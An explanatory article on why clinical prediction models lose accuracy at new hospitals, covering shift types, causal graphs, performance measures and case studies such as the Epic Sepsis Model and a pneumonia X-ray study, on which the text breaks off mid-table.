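# Why predictive models fail at new hospitals, and whether knowing how the data arise makes them more robust

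## How hospitals differ, and how the differences reach a model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has (a diagnosis) or a future event, such as death or a return to hospital (a prognosis). Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to test, admit or treat. Developers usually build a model from the records of one hospital or a few, and it often does worse at other hospitals.

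Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace the problem of models failing at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. In 1981 Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built from one site's data would ever work at others, because surveys had shown how much the frequency and presentation of diseases varied from place to place. Models have since become far better at fitting complicated patterns, including patterns peculiar to one hospital. Some researchers now propose using knowledge of how the data arise, above all of what causes what, to build models that work at other hospitals, but others doubt that this works in practice. Judging the dispute requires some vocabulary and a fairly concrete picture of where a hospital's data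 come from.

### What a model estimates

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient has it and Y = 0 if not. A prediction model estimates the conditional distribution P(Y|X), which gives the fraction of patients with similar records who have the outcome. Developers usually use standard training (technically, empirical risk minimisation), which means fitting the model that makes the smallest average error on the pooled training data. Standard training can use any pattern that lowers the error, whether it comes from the disease or from the habits of hospital staff.

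Developers then test the model on patients they held back from training. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits patterns that occur in the training patients only by chance. But the held-back patients came from the same hospital as the others, with the same scanners and the same office coding their charts. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that developers often take such a test as a guide to performance in new settings, even when the data there look different. They add that hospitals use the model on patients whose outcomes have not yet been confirmed, so they may have trouble noticing the model's failure.

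The source hospital supplies the data used to train the model, and the target hospital is where doctors use it. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. The data-generating process is everything that produces the recorded data: disease, patients' arrival, measurement, treatment, selection and coding. A mechanism is the part of that process by which a single variable arises from its direct causes. A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between training and use.

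### From illness to database row

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman with a fever and growing confusion has undiagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. How her illness appears in the database depends on half a dozen decisions, any of which another hospital might make differently.

A patient has to reach a hospital before it can record data about her. Her general practitioner may send her in at once or wait a day, and a hospital that mostly receives referred patients will record sicker people than the practitioner sees.

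Then someone decides whether to admit her, and to which ward. *Variability in intensive care unit admission among pregnant and postpartum women* compares similar women at different Canadian hospitals and reports a median odds ratio of 1.92, which means the odds of intensive care were typically almost twice as high at one hospital as at another. For patients on ventilators, *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* found rates from 0 to 100% across 546 hospitals, although 63.4% of those hospitals had no intensive care beds. Some of the variation between hospitals comes from differences in their patients rather than their policies. In *Variation in hospital admission in febrile children evaluated at the Emergency Department*, large differences between European departments mostly shrank once the researchers adjusted for the children's characteristics and severity of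 illness, but remained large in some groups. The researchers also adjusted for tests and therapy, which partly reflect local habits, so they may have removed some of the variation due to policy as well as the variation due to patients.

Hospitals differ in how many tests their doctors order. *Blood loss due to diagnostic testing in extremely preterm infants* reports that the median number of laboratory tests per infant over the first two days of life ranged from 6.5 at one European centre to 25 at another. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect that something is wrong, so patients with a result differ from patients without one, and a model can use the order itself as a predictor. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in when staff record information and what they record. Such a change can make a model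 fail even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same.

A model can also fail because a hospital uses a different scanner. Lasko and colleagues describe a model for deciding, from three-dimensional scans of the retina, whom to refer to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the internal test and 46% on images from another type of scanner. One part of the model mapped the layers of tissue in the raw image, and another recognised disease from the map. The developers retrained only the mapping part on the new scanner's images, and the error rate fell to 3%. Eye disease looked the same in both scanners' images once the tissue was mapped correctly.

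Hospitals also differ in when they prescribe a drug, so the same prescription can indicate different stages of disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A patient with a donepezil entry is close to severe dementia if the clinic prescribes the drug late, but probably much further from severe symptoms if the clinic prescribes it at the first signs.

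Finally, a coder turns the chart into diagnosis codes. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* checked the codes against the charts and found that the share of severe sepsis cases with the right code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals, with a median of 25.6%. A developer who relied on codes from the lowest-scoring hospital would train on a Y that equals 0 for about nine in ten patients who had severe sepsis. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* traces some of the missing codes to the charts, where sepsis was named in 88.9% of the coded cases but only 29% of the uncoded ones. So the woman's Y may depend on whether a doctor wrote down the word. Some patients have no Y at all, because whether anyone records an outcome also depends on local diagnostic and monitoring practice, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) stresses.

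Some differences between hospitals evidently do little harm, so Lasko and colleagues probably go too far when they conclude from all this that it is hard to see how any recorded variable could be stable across sites. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for shifts among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, among patients who came from nursing homes, and at one hospital when the number of two common blood tests changed. They found none between the sexes, and none when two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive version. Their detector compared the model's predictions and did not use patients' outcomes, so it would miss a change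 in how likely patients with a given record were to die if the predictions looked the same as before.

### Three sources of variation

Butler and colleagues sort these differences by source. Population-level shifts are changes in patients' ages, their other illnesses, how severe their disease is, and who has access to care. A model built on admitted patients may give the wrong risks in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of the disease.

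Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts concern what institutions do with their patients, including how they treat them, whom they admit and how they record their data. For example, a developer may train a model on body mass index measured by nurses, and a clinic may then use it with weights and heights that patients report themselves.

A definition-level shift changes what the data mean. When the official criteria for sepsis moved from inflammation (Sepsis-2) to organ dysfunction (Sepsis-3), a different set of patients counted as having sepsis, even though no one's health had changed.

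Butler and colleagues say that the categories overlap. For example, missing sepsis codes are an observation problem if the coder overlooked the chart, and a definition problem if two hospitals define sepsis differently.

### Four types of shift

Statisticians have a different way of sorting, by which part of the joint distribution changes. One can split that distribution in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

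Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The target hospital may have older patients, for instance, but a patient with given characteristics runs the same risk at both hospitals. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, for instance because a new treatment protocol improves the outcome for the same kind of patient. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, as when a disease is more common but produces the same symptoms. P(X|Y) can also change while P(Y) stays the same, as when new imaging equipment makes an equally common disease look different in the data.

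Label shift is the difference that most often surprises people. Suppose a clinic and a referral hospital use the same test, which detects 90% of diseased patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. At the clinic, 5% of patients have the disease, and at the referral hospital, 20% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic (5%) | Referral hospital (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 50 | 200 |
| Diseased with a positive test | 45 | 180 |
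| Healthy with a positive test | 95 | 80 |
| Share of positive tests that are right | 32% | 69% |

The test and the disease are the same, but the probability of disease after a positive result has more than doubled. A model that had estimated P(Y|X) at the clinic would estimate a 32% risk for patients who test positive at the referral hospital, when their real risk was 69%. If the referral hospital knows its prevalence, it can easily correct the estimate. The odds of disease before testing are 4.75 times as high there (20:80 against 5:95), so multiplying the model's odds by 4.75 turns 45:95 into 180:80.

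The table also shows why the names of the shifts can mislead. Positive tests rise from 14% of patients to 26%, so someone who looks only at the inputs will see a change in P(X) and may suspect a covariate shift. Butler and colleagues also think that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change at once, so a shift rarely fits just one name.

### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B. The absence of an arrow matters just as much, because it rules out a direct effect. Butler and colleagues use a graph with three nodes:

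asthma → admission ← heart failure

They assume that asthma and heart disease are independent in the general population, so knowing whether someone has one doesn't help predict whether they have the other. Both diseases lead to hospital admission, which makes admission a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram. Among people with the same value of a collider, its causes become associated. A hospital database includes only people who were patients there, so the two diseases are associated in its data.

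In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 10% have asthma and 10%, independently, have heart failure. Then 100 have both, 900 have only asthma, 900 have only heart failure and 8,100 have neither. A strict hospital admits only people with at least one of the diseases. Among its asthma patients, 100 in 1,000 have heart failure, or 10%. All 900 of its patients without asthma have heart failure, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained there would treat asthma as strong evidence against heart failure. A community hospital serving the same population admits all of these patients and half of the 8,100 people with neither disease. The heart failure rate among its asthma patients is still 10%, but among its patients without asthma it is 900 in 4,950, or 18%. Asthma therefore appears much less protective at the community hospital, solely because the admission policy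 is different.

A shift variable represents this in the graph. It is a node that stands for the hospital, with arrows to the mechanisms that differ between hospitals, which here means only admission. The link between asthma and heart failure among admitted patients is then a shortcut, an input pattern that predicts the outcome at the source hospital for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. Its opposite is a stable relationship, a conditional distribution that is the same at every hospital considered. Formal rules exist for finding stable relationships in a graph, but their results are only as reliable as the graph. Butler and colleagues suggest repairing the asthma model by weighting each admitted patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, which they note requires data on people the hospital did not admit. Even with those data, weighting would not be enough for the strict hospital,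 because it cannot restore a kind of patient the hospital never admitted.

The direction of the arrows also matters for the inputs. Smoking is a causal feature for lung cancer because it influences the outcome, while weight loss is an anti-causal feature because the cancer influences it. The direction is less obvious with images, and Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It would change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour on the screen, so there the image causes the label.

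### One change in the inputs, two causes

Knowing the statistical type of a shift without its cause can lead to the wrong correction, as Butler and colleagues illustrate with a fictional case. A sepsis model does well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators notice that the input data have different distributions at the two hospitals, so they try importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift. They refit the model, weighting each training patient by how common such inputs are at the target hospital relative to the original one. Performance hardly improves. They then learn that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would produce different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated.

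Suppose systolic blood pressure averages 8 points higher at the target hospital. If this is because its patients are older, a reading of 128 means the same at both hospitals, and P(Y|X) may well be unchanged as long as age is among the inputs. The old model can still be used, or weighting may help if it was too simple to fit old and young patients equally well. If instead the target hospital's monitors read 8 points too high, a patient with a reading of 128 would have had 120 at the source hospital, so P(Y|X) has changed. Weighting doesn't help here, because it gives more influence to source patients whose pressure really was 128. The solution is to subtract 8 from the target hospital's readings.

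A histogram of the readings could look the same in both cases. Outcomes from the target hospital could show that P(Y|X) had changed, but not why. Butler and colleagues list a changed mechanism, a shift in some unrecorded common cause and a selection effect as possible reasons, each with its own remedy.

Castro and colleagues made a similar list for medical images. They treat the patient's true anatomy as an unrecorded variable that affects the image, which lets them separate a change in patients' anatomy from a change in scanners.

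| What differs between hospitals | Their name for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' age, sex, genetics or habits | Population shift | Often none; weighting if the model is too simple |
| Labelling rules, or the labellers' experience | Annotation shift | Align the labels or redo them |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | Correct for the known prevalence |
| How the disease shows in the anatomy | Manifestation shift | None without strong assumptions |
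| Scanner, resolution or protocol | Acquisition shift | Align the images and standardise their intensity |

The fourth row shows that investigators can know exactly what has gone wrong and still have no way to fix it. They also can't assume that their graph is correct. Butler and colleagues concede that graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong.

### Why one measure can hold while another fails

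Whether a model performs worse at a new hospital depends on the measure. Researchers mostly report the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients to whom it assigns a risk of 10% will have the outcome.

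*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that each measure is unaffected by a different kind of shift. The AUROC depends on how the model's scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it, and so on P(X|Y), which label shift does not change. In the example of the clinic and the referral hospital, the AUROC is 0.90 at both (counting ties as half), even though a reported risk of 32% is far from correct at the referral hospital. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that the F1 score, which combines the share of positive results that are right with the share of cases found, does depend on prevalence. In the same example, it rises from 0.47 to 0.78 with no change in the test.

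Under covariate shift, by contrast, calibration carries over but the AUROC can change. Calibration carries over if the predicted risk equals the true risk at every value of X and the target hospital has no kind of patient that the source hospital lacked, because P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals. For example, suppose a model sorts patients into two groups with true risks of 10% and 50%, and predicts exactly those risks. With half the patients in each group, its AUROC is 0.74. At a hospital where 90% of patients are in the high-risk group, every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUROC is only 0.57, not much better than chance, because most patients have the same risk and are harder to tell apart.

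Van Amsterdam links this to whether a model's features cause the outcome or result from it. Prognostic models often use causes, so a different mix of patients should change their AUROC but not their calibration. Diagnostic models often use symptoms, which the disease causes, so he expects their calibration to change but not their AUROC. In a published collection of cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and later external validations did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about 8.2 times the variance (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models and the collection had no figures on calibration. Reviews of diagnostic models also find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which could not happen if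 label shift were the only change.

If van Amsterdam is right, finding that a model's AUROC and calibration both hold up at a new hospital is weaker evidence of robustness than finding that only one does, even though it looks like the best possible result. If neither measure changed, the two hospitals were probably too alike to test the model.

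## How much accuracy models lose at other hospitals

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the AUROC as 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At Michigan's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model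 caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 17% of stays without sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, that comes to about 22 correct alerts, 44 missed cases and 159 false alarms.

The model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, but MedCity News (2021) reports that it caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. The article also says the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that figure is its AUROC, not its accuracy. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while one that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%.

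Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. He said the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects a change of definition as well as a change of hospital, and these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

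Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. That is plausible, but these three features probably occur together at large referral hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

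AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all the external tests of this first version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest is slightly worse than chance, and the highest equals the best AUROC Epic had claimed.

### The revised version

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, with sepsis now defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria rather than by billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

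Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four health systems. To compare its performance fairly across the systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
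| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that it flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results roughly matched the developer's figures. The old version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. But the comparison favours the new version, because it had been adapted to each site and the researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition that only the new one had been trained to predict. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how well the new version would do without local adaptation. Although their study is good evidence that the new version works better than the old one, it provides hardly any evidence that a model can move between hospitals unchanged.

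Performance still varied a good deal. The two systems with the lowest AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, contributed data only from large referral centres, which fits the pattern at the nine networked hospitals. At Emory and MetroHealth, most patients with sepsis already met the criteria in the emergency department, and these cases seem easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long hospital stay.

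The thresholds matter more in practice than the AUROCs. Emory identified 60% of cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to identify the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases, but its AUROC would have been the same. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

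The reported AUROCs leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. How quickly a hospital takes and processes blood samples therefore affects how many patients the model can help. The researchers think the exclusions may also explain part of the variation between sites.

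The figures also depend on what counts as a prediction. The AUROCs in the table count each visit once. When the researchers instead treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, the AUROCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one that was correct.

### One kind of model at ten hospitals

A commercial product's track record reflects differences in versions, definitions and thresholds as well as differences between hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, avoided most of this problem by fitting the same simple type of model separately for each hospital. They drew 1,631 stays from each of the ten largest hospitals in eICU, a public database of American intensive care records. For each hospital they fitted a logistic regression,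 which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. It predicted death in hospital from 14 standard inputs, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values from the first 24 hours. They then tested each hospital's model at the others, and repeated the process with 100 random samples.

The median loss of AUROC was only 0.018. In the middle half of the results, the change ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so models quite often did better at a new hospital than at their own. One hospital's model had a much larger median loss, 0.087. That hospital had the most patients in the database and an unusually low death rate.

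Some of this spread is probably noise. The researchers tested each model at its own hospital on the 10% of patients they had held back, or about 163 people. At most of these hospitals, between 6 and 15 of those patients would have died, and an AUROC based on so few deaths can easily be off by several hundredths.

Calibration suffered more than ranking. The researchers measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be, and below 1 if they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The median slope at other hospitals was 0.853, and a quarter of the results were below 0.725. At a slope of 0.725, and with no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 2% would really have a risk of 5.6%, and those with a predicted risk of 80% would have a risk of 73%. But the slope was typically only 0.074 lower at other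 hospitals than at home. Many of the models' predictions must therefore have been too extreme even at home, probably because the models were trained on so few patients.

When Singh and colleagues grouped the hospitals into four US regions and moved models between regions, the losses almost disappeared. The median loss of AUROC was 0.001 and the median slope was 0.968. They attribute this to pooling hospitals. However, they also trained the regional models on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, which would have reduced overfitting even if every patient had come from one hospital. All the hospitals belonged to a single provider's remote-monitoring programme, so they may resemble one another more than American hospitals in general do.

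The researchers also checked whether the models underestimated risk more often for some groups of patients than for others. They looked at patients who died although their predicted risk was below the average death rate at the test hospital, and who might therefore have received too little attention. They compared how often this happened among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with how often it happened among everyone else. The median difference between the two groups was 9.3 percentage points when models moved between hospitals and 4.0 points when they moved between regions. Which group had the higher rate varied.

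The hospital figure probably overstates systematic unfairness. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, perhaps three to seven of whom died, so a single death could change the rate by 14 points or more. The researchers also ignored the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up rather than cancel out. The regional figure comes from larger samples, so it deserves more weight. A hospital that checked only the overall AUROC and calibration could easily miss a gap as large as the regional one.

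### The average over published models

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, searched for every machine-learning model that uses routine records to give early warning of deterioration in intensive care. They found 572 studies published before December 2023. Only 84 of these (14.7%) included external validation, although the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% a few years later.

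The AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals than in the internal test (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). The researchers had expected a larger drop, based on earlier work. But their statistical method gives extreme results little weight, and the changes varied widely, from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

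The true loss may be larger than 0.037. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that researchers who plan to test a model elsewhere may take more care to make it robust, so the 488 untested models might lose more. They saw no obvious publication bias, but a search of published studies can't find external tests that went badly and were never published.

The estimate of the average loss could also be too high, because when a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in the internal test. The best score is usually partly due to luck, so that algorithm would do somewhat worse on any new patients, even at the same hospital. Some of the average loss is therefore not caused by the change of hospital. I would not guess which of these biases is larger.

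The 84 studies behind the average also rely heavily on the same data. Seventy used one or both of two public American databases, eICU and MIMIC, and 36 used nothing else. MIMIC comes from a single hospital. The average loss of 0.037 therefore mostly describes models moved into, out of or between the same few datasets, and there is little reason to expect the same loss in, say, a German district hospital.

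### When the ranking survives and the alerts do not

Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the losses look mild partly because almost everyone reports the AUROC. Their example is the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a competition to predict sepsis early from clinical data. Its utility score rewarded predictions made between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. At the new hospital the AUROC fell only a little, but the utility score was worse than it would have been with no predictions.

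This can happen because an alert, unlike the AUROC, depends on whether a score passes a fixed threshold. Suppose a correct alert earns 5 points and a false alarm loses 1 (these are not the challenge's rules). Suppose also that the equipment at the target hospital makes every patient look a little sicker, so all the scores rise but the patients' order stays the same.

| Per 1,000 patients, 70 of them with sepsis | Source hospital | Target hospital |
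|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 42 | 66 |
| False alarms | 93 | 465 |
| Points | 210 − 93 = +117 | 330 − 465 = −135 |

The AUROC is the same at both hospitals, but the model scores below zero at the target hospital. Staff there would be better off switching it off, which would score zero. Raising the threshold would restore the original result completely. This kind of loss is more harmful than one would judge from the AUROC, and easier to repair.

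Something similar happened to real models in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), which took three models trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested them at Emory University. For one of the three, a standard image-recognition network called VGG-16, the AUROC for cancer fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. But at the threshold chosen on the Duke images, it flagged 7 of 42 benign images at Duke and 43 of 76 at Emory. It also caught a larger share of the cancers at Emory, 26 of 27 compared with 29 of 36, so its scores had evidently shifted upwards.

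The researchers were mainly interested in another of the three, IAIA-BL, which they had designed so that a radiologist could check its reasoning. It compares the edge of a mass with stored examples of smooth, blurred and spiky edges, and calculates the probability of cancer from the type of edge. To stop it from using the surrounding tissue, they trained it partly on images in which a radiologist had outlined the mass. One might expect a model that uses the same part of the image as a radiologist to work at any hospital.

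Its AUROC for cancer still fell from 0.84 to 0.74 at Emory. (One passage of the paper also gives 0.84 for Emory, but only 0.74 is consistent with the reported average loss of 0.12 across the three models.) The third model, a relative of IAIA-BL trained without the outlines, fell from 0.88 to 0.69. The Emory sample had only 58 women, and the confidence intervals for the two sites overlapped for every model, so these losses are rough estimates and the differences between the models are even less reliable.

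IAIA-BL did respond mainly to the mass. The share of its strongest responses that fell inside the radiologist's box was 0.94 at Duke and 1.00 at Emory, though the Emory boxes were looser, which made a high share easier to reach. Moffett and colleagues conclude that the background cannot explain the loss. This rules out shortcuts based on the background, but not those based on the mass itself, since the scanner affects how both look. About 80% of the Duke test images came from GE machines, and all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines.

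The model's AUROC for classifying edges fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.63. Part of this drop may come from the labels. One radiologist judged all the edges at Duke, in both the training and test images, while several judged those at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about edges. Some of the model's apparent errors may be cases where the Duke radiologist would have disagreed with the Emory ones. The cancer labels don't have this problem because they came from biopsies at both sites.

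### Appendicitis and heart failure

Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, moved models for children with suspected appendicitis between two German cities. They trained them on 430 patients at a specialised children's hospital in Regensburg and tested them on 301 patients at a general hospital in Düsseldorf. These are the results for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and did best overall:

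| AUROC | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have appendicitis? | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Will the child have surgery? | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Is the appendicitis complicated? | 0.90 | 0.75 |

All three losses are well above the average for intensive care. By another common measure, however, the prediction of surgery improved. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients really have the outcome as the threshold varies, rose from 0.92 in Regensburg to 0.96 in Düsseldorf. It rose because surgery was far more common in Düsseldorf, at 80.5% of patients compared with 38.4%. Random guessing would score 0.81 in Düsseldorf and 0.38 in Regensburg, so the 0.96 is less impressive than the 0.92.

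The researchers know both hospitals well enough to explain many of the differences. Family doctors and paediatricians in Düsseldorf tended to refer children to the surgeons once appendicitis was fairly clear, while Regensburg also admitted children with vague abdominal pain for observation. In Düsseldorf, children of 14 and over went to the general surgeons, so they aren't in the data. The two hospitals also recorded ultrasound scans differently, and one of the model's inputs, the blood flow in the appendix, was missing for every patient in Düsseldorf.

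The models didn't seem to rely on anything odd. For diagnosis, the most important inputs at both hospitals were probably much the same ones a doctor would have chosen: the diameter of the appendix, whether it was visible on the scan, and signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen.

A model that identifies heart failure in patients' records lost much less accuracy. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,800 clinical notes from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. The best model, a logistic regression on notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions, had an AUROC of 0.968 when trained and tested on both hospitals together. It again reached 0.968 when trained only on Beth Israel Deaconess and tested on Massachusetts General, and 0.927 in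 the other direction.

However, this task was unusually easy to transfer. The model detects whether a note's author has stated that the patient has heart failure, rather than predicting who will develop it. Its strongest predictors were the abbreviation "CHF" and the phrase "congestive heart failure", which mean the same thing at any English-speaking hospital. The researchers also had people read and label the notes from both hospitals by the same procedure, so the outcome was defined the same way at both. They also seem to have chosen some of the keywords from both hospitals' notes, in which case the test was not fully external.

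The contrast with appendicitis suggests that the distance between two hospitals matters less than whether the link between inputs and outcome depends on local habits. Two examples can't establish this, particularly as the Boston hospitals are neighbours, unlike the German ones.

### From the size of a loss to its cause

A model may do worse in external validation because no model could do as well at the new hospital as this one did at its original hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers also train a model on the new hospital's own patients and report how well it does. If this local model is much better, the original model missed something that can be learned from the new hospital's data. If it is no better, the new hospital's patients are harder to tell apart, or its records contain less information.

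The appendicitis study nearly makes this comparison. The researchers retrained their models on all the Regensburg patients plus 80% of those from Düsseldorf, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The local data barely helped. The random forest's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for diagnosis, fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for surgery, and stayed at 0.75 for complications.

One explanation is that no model could have reached 0.96 in Düsseldorf. If family doctors had already filtered out many of the children who clearly did not have appendicitis, the rest would be harder to classify, and the original model might have transferred about as well as any model could. Marcinkevičs and colleagues point to the differences in missing and recorded data. The test is too weak to decide between these explanations. It used only about 60 children, and most of the patients in the retraining data still came from Regensburg,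 so a model trained only on many Düsseldorf patients might have done better.

To look for the cause of the lost accuracy, Singh and colleagues tested whether patients' recorded data differed between hospitals, and found a significant difference for every pair. But the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy, so a hospital cannot reliably predict how badly a model will do by measuring how unusual its patients are. This agrees with the Toronto study, where some changes in the data did no visible harm.

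They then tried to find out which variables the hospital affects directly. They used Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that finds the causal graphs compatible with the statistical dependencies in the data, allowing for unrecorded common causes. They included the hospital as a variable, and the resulting graph had arrows from the hospital to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. The other inputs also differed between hospitals, but only because they depend on these variables.

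This leaves far fewer possible causes than if everything differed. Still, the researchers caution that they use the graph as a compact summary of the dependencies, not as proof of what causes what. They also did not connect the arrows to the losses in accuracy. For instance, the graph shows that temperature differs directly between hospitals, but that could be because of the thermometers, the patients or the nurses' routines, and the difference may not have reduced the models' accuracy at all. Finding out whether it did would mean dividing the measured loss among the candidate changes, which requires further methods and assumptions.

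## Experiments on medical images: when a model recognises the hospital

An experiment can show more about why a model fails than a comparison of two hospitals' records can. The researcher changes one thing, such as the mix of training patients or a mark in the corner of an image, and checks whether the model's predictions change. Many experiments on medical images study the same shortcut. A model can often identify the hospital an image came from, and the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis.

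### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana to train and test convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled images.

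| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Share with pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

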